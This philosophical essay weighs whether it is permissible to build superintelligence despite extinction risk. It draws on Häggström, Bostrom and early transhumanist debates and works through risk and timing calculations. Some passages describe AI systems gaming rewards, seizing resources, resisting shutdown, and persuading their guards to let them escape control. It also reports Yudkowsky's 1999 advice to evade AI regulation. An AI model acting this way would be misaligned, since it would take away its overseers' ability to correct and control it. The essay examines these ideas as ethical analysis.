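# Is It Permissible to Build Advanced AI Knowing That It Might End in Catastrophe?

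## The choice and the terms needed to judge it

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches and then exceeds human ability. Some of their leaders and employees say that the result might kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. Whether it is permissible for them to do so is a question in the ethics of risk. The question mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

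In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline. He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. The release caused no catastrophe, but that is little evidence of whether the risk was reasonable, since a driver who lands safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

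Häggström lists three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a disaster. The stakes with AI are far larger, since a powerful model could do enormous good but could also kill eight billion people rather than four. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Altman asked almost none of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

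That seems right about the missing consent. An unknown risk could be smaller or larger than 1%, so the missing probability supports restraint only with a further premise. Häggström's premise is that developers must show before release that the risk is small. The implications of the difference in stakes are less clear. Hardly anyone would risk four lives to save five minutes, but people do risk their lives for large benefits. If AI could cure most diseases, the ratio of gain to loss might be much better than in the taxi case. Häggström concludes that the companies are acting impermissibly. Someone who expects greater benefits from AI could agree with him about the taxi and still reject that conclusion.

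The usual argument that an AI system might kill people concerns alignment, the task of making the system pursue the goals its makers intend or ought to intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini survey this argument for philosophers in *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers train many systems by rewarding good results, and they cannot foresee everything the reward will encourage. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might acquire money and computing power and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal, and it might then come into conflict with people over resources. Critics reply that humans design these systems and can design them safely, or that a truly intelligent system would reflect on a monstrous goal and drop it. Bales and colleagues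 find little consensus about how likely a catastrophe is, and they present the arguments as plausible but not proven.

### The three options

Companies release AI models one after another, and Häggström warns that a risk accepted for one release returns with the next. A driver who jumped a bridge every day, with a 1% risk of death each time, would more likely than not be dead after 69 days. The moral argument is easier to follow if we simplify to a single launch, when a superintelligent system goes into use and either goes well or causes catastrophe. Humanity then has three options.

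| Option | What may follow | Whom it affects, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | Disease, ageing, war and other dangers continue | People alive today die at roughly the usual ages; later generations live unless some other catastrophe prevents it |
| Launch now | Very large benefits, or an existential catastrophe | Everyone alive shares the danger and perhaps the benefits; the outcome may also decide whether later generations exist |
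| Launch later | The same two outcomes after a wait, with a lower chance of catastrophe if the time goes into making the system safe | People who die during the wait miss the benefits; those who survive it face a smaller danger at launch |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that remains if nobody launches advanced AI. Waiting therefore exposes people to risk, and the amount differs from person to person. Suppose, for illustration, that ten years of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe at launch from 20% to 10%, while other dangers carry a 0.3% chance of catastrophe each year. Launching now gives humanity an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting gives it about an 87% chance, which is the 97% chance of surviving the decade multiplied by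 the 90% chance of a good launch. Waiting is therefore better for humanity as a whole. But an 88-year-old woman would probably die before the later launch, so if a good launch would save her life, launching now is better for her.

How much her loss matters compared with the survival of humanity depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, which here means people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, even if our choice decides whether they exist. Someone with an impersonal view will usually accept a much longer wait for advanced AI.

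Some people close to the industry support launching later. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee in September 2026. In November, he said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He argued that if a company slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead, and he thought closing this security gap would take at least months. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

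### Best, permissible, and whose decision

People who argue publicly about AI often don't distinguish between whether building it would be best, whether building it is permissible, and who may decide. A change to the taxi case separates these questions. Suppose one of your relatives is gravely ill. If the driver waits for the bridge, she has a 10% chance of dying. If the driver jumps, she reaches the hospital in time, again with a 1% chance that all four people die in a crash. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we count only deaths, waiting leads to 0.1 expected deaths (10% of one life) and jumping leads to 0.04 (1% of four lives), so jumping is best by that measure.

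Jumping might still be wrong. An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, which is usually a lower standard than being the best act. For example, people may spend money on a holiday even when the money would do more good elsewhere. But many philosophers think that other people's claims can also rule out the act with the best expected result. Jumping is a risk imposition, an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. The driver can justify it to the ill passenger ex ante, by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, because her chance of dying falls from 10% to 1%. He cannot justify it this way to you or your healthy relative, because your chances of dying each rise from zero to 1%. An ex post justification depends on how each person actually fares. If the car ends up in the canal, he will have no ex post justification to give any of you.

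Even if jumping is the right choice, that does not by itself give the driver the authority to make it alone when his three passengers can speak for themselves. Nor would their consent make the choice right, since passengers can agree unanimously to something foolish.

Much in the AI case depends on whether humanity resembles the ill passenger or the healthy ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, which in effect treats everyone as the ill passenger.

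### What the builders say about the danger

None of the leading developers can claim not to know about the risk. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei put the risk that year at between 10 and 25%, and Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Häggström, who collects these remarks, adds that when OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the letter, it wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the question needed further research. He compares this with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but could not quite rule it out, and the project went ahead.

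Developers have since become more explicit. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the danger, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the danger, a chance of more than 10% within the next decade, and his admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

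In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the filing's warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the warning applied to advanced systems that developers build and operate without enough safeguards and oversight. A finance professor notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of dangers in such filings. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, though it is good evidence that the company knows one is possible.

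The percentages people quote for AI risk refer to different events. People in the field talk about p(doom), their probability of doom, but some use "doom" to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hubinger's figure is for extinction, as is the 10 to 20% that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put it above 50% in an interview, according to Business Today's *AI could end humanity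 in...*.

Christiano told an interviewer that the risk of an AI takeover in the year from November 2026 was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. In lectures he gave that month, he called the chance of takeover something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A takeover need not mean extinction, though he has written that most people could die if humanity permanently loses control.

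At the low end, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on a project in which AI systems forecast a chance of under 0.5% that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030, and under 5% by 2050. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who runs his own AI company, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. Forecasters usually earn trust by making predictions and waiting to see what happens, but as Harford points out, nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Although the figures are too rough for precise calculations, they show that many well-informed people, including some who are building advanced AI, think the danger is far from negligible.

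Most of these forecasts also don't give the chance of catastrophe if someone launches, which is the probability a moral judgement needs. A forecast for the next year or decade also depends on how likely it is that anyone builds superintelligence by then. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover required superintelligence, his 10% risk of takeover would imply a risk of around 30% once superintelligence exists. Christiano did not make this calculation, and his two figures may rest on different assumptions, so the 30% is only a rough guide.

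### Disagreement about facts and about principle

People who disagree about building AI may disagree about the facts, about moral principle, or about both. One test is whether they would still disagree if they agreed on every probability. LeCun and Häggström might well stop arguing if they could settle how dangerous the systems are. Amodei and Häggström have both put the risk in double digits, yet Amodei runs a leading AI company and Häggström calls such work impermissible. Part of their disagreement could still be factual, since developers often say that if they stopped, someone else would build the same thing, and that is a claim about what would happen. The rest is a disagreement of principle about how great a danger a good purpose can justify and whether anyone may impose that danger on people who have not agreed to it.

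Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, dispute the facts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. If they are right, self-interest, concern for others and respect for rights would all forbid launching it, because doing so would almost certainly kill everyone alive, including the builders, and prevent all later generations. The only theories that might permit it are those on which a tiny chance of an immense gain can outweigh nearly anything.

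Very small risks are also fairly easy to judge. Häggström would not object to a model with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of ending civilisation, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. The hard cases lie between about 1% and 50%, where most estimates from developers and their critics fall. Neither limit is sharp, and even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Within this range, people can accept the same probabilities and forecast of benefits and still reach opposite verdicts. At 10%, someone who compares the expected years of life with and without a launch may favour launching, while someone who thinks nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent will refuse.

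## How early transhumanists argued about taking the risk

People were arguing about whether to build superintelligence before the companies now trying to build it existed. Around 2000, the argument took place mostly among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Most of them wanted superintelligence. Several also thought that it, or some other new technology, might kill everyone, and they drew opposite conclusions about whether to hurry or stop.

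### Good and Vinge

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

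That proviso is easy to overlook, and the argument for an explosion doesn't show that it will hold. Good later came to doubt it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* that Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought that Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence of his own idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop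 working after it. He thought human extinction was one possible result, and was not sure it was the worst, considering how people treat animals.

Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a mind under control. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to set him free. Developers could build rules into the machine instead, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

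Vinge accepted that superintelligence might be technically impossible. If it was possible, he thought it would happen even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, and suggested putting more effort into using computers to extend human intelligence, alongside research on AI.

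If Vinge was right, humanity as a whole can't choose never to build superintelligence, although any one developer can still refuse to. Many transhumanists accepted his prediction, so they turned their attention from whether to build it to how soon.

### The race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about twenty when he based a plan on this prediction. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed that a small nonprofit, and later an industry of open-source programmers, should build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. The nonprofit was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete, so the plan shows how the argument began rather than what he believes today.

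The case for hurrying rested on nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, including weapons and devices that copy themselves. With one step filled in from another of his essays, the argument went like this:

1. Someone will develop this kind of nanotechnology soon, probably by about 2010.
2. A war fought with it will probably follow, and might kill everyone.
3. Banning nanotechnology won't prevent the war, because rogue states or terrorists will develop it instead.
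4. A superintelligence would have enough power to prevent the catastrophe.
5. AI is the only route to superintelligence that people could speed up enough to get there in time.
6. People should therefore build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody changed the pace of research and none of the other technologies came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 50% chance by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and new investment, he moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, in 2040. AI would have to arrive about ten years sooner to come before nanotechnology. He thought this was feasible because AI was relatively easy to invest in and accelerate, but he thought uploading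 had no chance of catching up.

He admitted that he found the war hard to picture. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop military nanotechnology and then use it for blackmail or attack, while other people tried to steal it or seize power. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, and that there was a significant chance nobody would survive.

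Yudkowsky defined failure as an event that sterilises Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, since only that would permanently prevent the Singularity. Widespread war and billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". This ranks the survival of intelligent life above the survival of the people alive at the time. He applied the same ranking in case nanotechnology came first, and wanted people to design space stations in advance so that some part of humanity could survive the resulting war. He said everyone would also try to save the six billion people on Earth, but that the species had priority over individuals, including himself.

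He thought the most effective preparation was to design a crude AI that could make up for its flaws with the huge computing power nanotechnology would provide, so that people could run it soon after nanotechnology arrived. If that failed, they might try to boost human brains with tiny implants, perhaps with fewer safety precautions. He also suggested storing knowledge about AI in Australia, which might survive a nuclear war, so that civilisation could do better on its next attempt ten or fifty years later.

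### How he compared the options

In an appendix on what he called navigation, Yudkowsky proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value. In his example, a bold action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while a cautious action has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity.

Which action is better depends on how good the future is if neither the Singularity nor war happens. The chance of that is 20% after the bold action and 35% after the cautious one. Suppose the Singularity has a value of 1, war 0, and a future with neither v. The bold action is worth 0.50 + 0.20v and the cautious action 0.45 + 0.35v, so the cautious action is better whenever v is greater than one third.

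Yudkowsky did not work this out and said he never used the arithmetic directly, but his other views imply a very low v. He thought life as we know it was unstable and would end when people either blew themselves up or invented better minds, so a peaceful century without superintelligence would only postpone the danger. Someone who thinks humanity could do well for centuries without superintelligence could use the same formula and choose caution.

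The deadline also affected what kind of AI Yudkowsky would accept. Some transhumanists preferred uploading because they expected a mind that began as a human to be kinder. Yudkowsky replied that sabotaging AI for this reason would make both routes less likely and war more likely. He did not think humanity was in a position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

### The public and the engineers

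Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the plan, some out of deep moral conviction and some because of what they had seen on *Star Trek*. He wrote that supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. He recommended keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move it to Australia or even China. If a government banned AI completely, he thought the project might have to continue in secret, with anonymous programmers.

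He thought the easiest and safest path was one where hardly anyone outside a technophile minority heard about the Singularity or believed in it. He recognised an ethical question about leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it somewhat moot because everyone would find out eventually. Still, he held that writers must not lie, and that it would be wrong to get readers attached to a wonderful future and then use that attachment to persuade them that there was no risk.

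He wanted the engineers to decide how to design the final AI. He feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve at the last moment or demand unworkable safety rules, and he also rejected a vote of the whole planet. He saw the design decisions as engineering questions, and thought that treating them as political would invite everyone to interfere. But knowing how an AI works doesn't settle how much danger six billion other people should face. He argued in the plan that building AI is best, but gave almost no argument that a few programmers should be allowed to decide this for everyone.

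### Why not wait?

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) also gave reasons against delay that did not depend on the deadline. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that waiting a generation would not change those options. Meanwhile, 150,000 people were dying every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the Singularity. He added that a significant delay would require coercion, which would probably drive the key technologies into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.

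The claim that waiting would not change the options is doubtful, because a delay might give people time to learn how to make a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky saw less need for this at the time because he thought a superintelligent mind would probably also be highly ethical. He was less confident that its ethics would resemble human kindness, and he had begun to work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to be good for people.

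He also explained why he would not try to slow nanotechnology, although he thought it would lead to war. Some transhumanists feared AI and placed their hopes in nanotechnology. He argued that if each side tried to suppress the other's technology, both would fall behind people with less foresight. He expected regulation of nanotechnology to spread to AI as well. He supported limits on the proliferation of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, but thought that suppressing their development would be suicidal.

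His last reason was humility, since he could not rule out that AI would need hardware only nanotechnology could provide. That is a fair point, but he did not apply it evenly. If he was too uncertain to hold back nanotechnology despite its dangers, he should also have hesitated before rushing to build AI, which was dangerous too.

### Relinquishment and its opponents

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared some of these fears and wanted people to stop. In an October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, he predicted that by 2029 people should be able to build large numbers of computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the time. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He worried most about self-replication,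 because a robot or an engineered organism might make copies of itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also warned that a small group might build one without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require.

Joy's remedy, which he called relinquishment, was for people to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and to limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the physicists who built the atomic bomb, whose project gained its own momentum, and he wanted scientists to take personal responsibility before the same thing happened again. He hoped that inspections and a professional code of conduct could make relinquishment work.

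Joy and Yudkowsky both thought that nanotechnology might kill everyone. They disagreed mainly about whether people could stop its development. If they could, relinquishing the technology, as Joy proposed, would remove the danger without creating a superintelligence, but if they couldn't, responsible people who relinquished it would leave it to everyone else. Neither man had strong evidence, since nobody had tried to relinquish a technology with so many profitable uses.

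The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group co-founded by the philosopher Max More, soon replied to Joy with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which argues that relinquishment is unrealistic and that Joy ignored people who had already thought about these dangers. In 2004 More proposed the Proactionary Principle, a general rule that treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under this rule, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, and should count what people would lose through the restriction, including benefits that never arrive.

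More's rule puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology, while Häggström puts it on the developers. More's rule makes most sense when people can learn from their mistakes and correct them, which nobody could do after extinction. It also calls for measures in proportion to how likely and how large the harm is, so someone who accepts it and puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still support very strict limits on AI.

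Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on building artificial brains, openly accepted the danger. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict over artilects, his word for artificial intellects vastly superior to humans. A war between Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would want to prevent it, might kill billions of people. De Garis sympathised with the Cosmists, who think creating godlike minds is worth the risk that those minds will exterminate humanity.

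Yudkowsky had similarly written that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, all of humanity might still share the goal of creating it, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He did not find the prospect attractive, and he required supporters of the Singularity to accept the same fate as everyone else. But accepting a fate does not give someone permission to impose it on others. Häggström's taxi driver is not entitled to jump the bridge just because he would die in the crash along with his passengers.

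The Cosmist position is also much harder to defend to the people at risk than the nanotechnology argument, because a Cosmist has to tell them that other minds will be worth more than they are, while Yudkowsky could tell them that AI was their best chance of survival.

### Bostrom's middle position

Nick Bostrom looked for a position between racing ahead and relinquishment. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Even if people can't stop a technology permanently, they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, it would be better to have a vaccine before anyone can make the virus it protects against.

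Bostrom applied this idea to superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will probably have to take the risk one day. A superintelligence that arrived before nanotechnology might protect people from it, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to face both risks. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to be the way to minimise the overall risk.

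Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 30% chance of destroying humanity, superintelligence has a 20% chance, and a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving it and then an 80% chance of surviving superintelligence, so the total risk is 44%.

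But hurrying might make superintelligence more dangerous. In this example, if hurrying raises its risk from 20% to more than 44%, it would be safer to let nanotechnology come first. Developing superintelligence "with great care" can therefore conflict with developing it "as soon as possible", and Bostrom does not say in his argument about the order of technologies how much speed to give up for care. In *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, he gave safety priority over speed because of the enormous number of future lives at stake.

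### Yudkowsky changes his mind

By then Yudkowsky had abandoned his plan to go ahead at full speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising that it would have killed people, himself included, insofar as the proposal was coherent enough to do anything. He thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world, since he had never come close to building the system. But he refused to excuse himself, because he had intended to build it.

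He had known for years that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he believed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he began to think about Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure was a real possibility. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

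Before 2002 he had written careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not prevent the disaster. Being better than every rival project does not prevent it either, since an AI that is less dangerous than the others can still kill everyone. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

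Yudkowsky now thought that a carelessly built AI would almost certainly be fatal. He had also changed his rule for acting under ignorance. In 2000 he chose whichever action seemed to give the best odds. By 2008 he thought that people who don't understand a danger can't calculate those odds, because they don't know how bad their mistakes will be.

Readers pressed Yudkowsky to say what standard of safety the new rule required. Samantha Atkins doubted that any human could ever be 100% certain that an AI would not destroy humanity. Another commenter asked whether 99.9% or 99.99% would be enough. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted a precise definition of friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property at the start, assuming its hardware worked correctly. He was not looking for complete certainty that the AI would do the right thing.

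### Shane Legg's objection

The most important disagreement in the comments below Yudkowsky's post came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg understood Yudkowsky's strategy as solving safety first and then building a powerful AI. He thought this was risky for two reasons. First, people who studied safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. Second, solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited for the solution was unlikely to finish first. Their commitment to safety, however complete, would not save anyone if somebody else launched the first powerful AI.

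Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky added that developers can't add safety to a finished AI, because what the system will try to do depends on its whole design. He had already found basic problems that looked deadly to him, while other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding them. He suspected that these researchers feared being beaten by a rival more vividly than they feared killing six billion people.

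Legg then repeated that if someone was going to launch a superintelligence, he would rather it be one that would probably kill us than one that almost certainly would. He concluded that people should try to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever builds it. Nesov partly agreed, saying he would launch an AI known to have even a 1% chance of going well if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he thought safety was such a small target that slightly safer designs would usually miss it completely. He preferred to persuade the leading project to stop and let a safety team work on its design.

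Nesov's reply depends on that claim about the target. Legg's advice is sensible if a little more care makes a superintelligence a little less likely to kill everyone. But if nearly every design fails until someone solves the whole problem, everyone may die even when a careful builder wins the race.

Another commenter, Yvain, suggested as a compromise that a careful team should keep working on safety for as long as it could still be confident of beating its rivals. Carl Shulman, replying to someone else in the same discussion, accepted that it can make sense to cut precautions in order to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people go wrong when they use this argument in a biased way.

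A simple example supports Shulman's warning. Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first, and its AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. By cutting precautions, it could raise both figures to 40%. If its rivals' AI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, cutting precautions lowers the total risk from 76% to 70%. If the rivals' AI would actually have a 50% chance, cutting precautions raises the total risk from 44% to 46%. The team's decision depends on how reckless it thinks its rivals are, and a team that wants to win has a motive to exaggerate that recklessness.

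### What happened to the nanotechnology argument

The case for outracing nanotechnology needed several premises, and events have tested only some of them.

| Premise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would probably arrive by about 2010 | Nobody had built it by late 2026 |
| It would lead to a war that might kill everyone | Untested, because the weapons did not arrive |
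| Nobody could prevent its development | Untested, since no government had to try |
| A determined effort could produce a self-improving AI by 2010 | Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2010, or by late 2026 |
| A superintelligence built in a hurry would protect humanity | Yudkowsky gave up this belief in late 2002 |

Because the weapons did not appear, there was no deadline, and so no reason to accept a more dangerous AI in order to have it sooner. Yudkowsky can fairly be blamed for his overconfidence, though not simply for failing to predict the future. He had given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, which was far too confident for someone who proposed to stake everyone's life on the date.

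The belief that a superintelligence would protect people was a more serious mistake, because it would have undermined the plan even if nanotechnology had arrived on time. Building an AI that will almost certainly kill everyone doesn't protect people from a war that might kill them. Yudkowsky found this mistake by thinking harder about AI, not because events refuted him, so in principle he could have found it before he recommended going ahead.

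The reasoning was defensible given its premises. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 10%. Waiting is better for humanity's survival unless other dangers have more than an 11% chance of destroying it during those ten years, or about 1.2% a year. If nanotechnology had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and a one-in-three chance of killing everyone once it did, it would add a risk of about 17%, and launching at once would be safer. Reviving the argument today with engineered pandemics or nuclear war in place of nanotechnology would require showing that the danger is comparably large and that a superintelligence would reduce it. Legg already substitutes a rival's AI for nanotechnology in his objection.

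One of Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying was that people die every day, many of them from old age, and a superintelligence that could cure ageing might save a large share of them. This reason did not depend on nanotechnology, and people still die in similar numbers today.

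## Expected value for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the argument that delay causes deaths. Concern for future lives led him to put safety first in 2003. Here he leaves those lives out and asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He finds that a launch is often good for them even at a high risk of extinction, though usually after some delay.

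### The surgery analogy

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months without an operation. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

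The two analogies differ in what happens to someone who refuses the gamble. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. If humanity refuses to build superintelligence, about 170,000 people will still die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

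He limits the argument to the interests of existing people and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately.

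The analogy fits some people better than others. An 88-year-old with a failing heart is in the patient's position. A healthy 20-year-old also has a fatal condition, but it probably won't kill her for sixty years, and few surgeons would recommend a dangerous operation this year for a disease that slow. The analogy also leaves out consent, which surgeons get from the patient before operating.

### Launch now or never

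The simplest of Bostrom's models compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left if it is never launched, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

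With an extinction risk of x, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life. That is more than 40 years if x is below 97%.

The argument doesn't depend on the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40. Launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, launching would raise quality-adjusted life expectancy at any risk below 67%. Most of the developers' own estimates of the risk are below 33%.

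The 97% is the risk above which launching now is worse than never launching. Below it, launching later may still be better than launching now. Someone who could launch today at a 90% risk, or in ten years at a 10% risk, would be foolish to launch today merely because 90% is below 97%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore lets people choose the launch date. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls to p₀ × exp(−rt) after t years of safety work, where r measures how fast safety improves. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105.

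A launch after t years gives a person this many expected years of life:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second term multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years they would then live.

To find the best date, consider what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer when the risk is p. For each year of waiting:

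- The risk falls by about rp, which is worth rp/m₁ expected years, and people also live through the year itself.
- People have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost them (1 − p)/m₁ expected years.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss, so rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Solving for p gives the risk at which people should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

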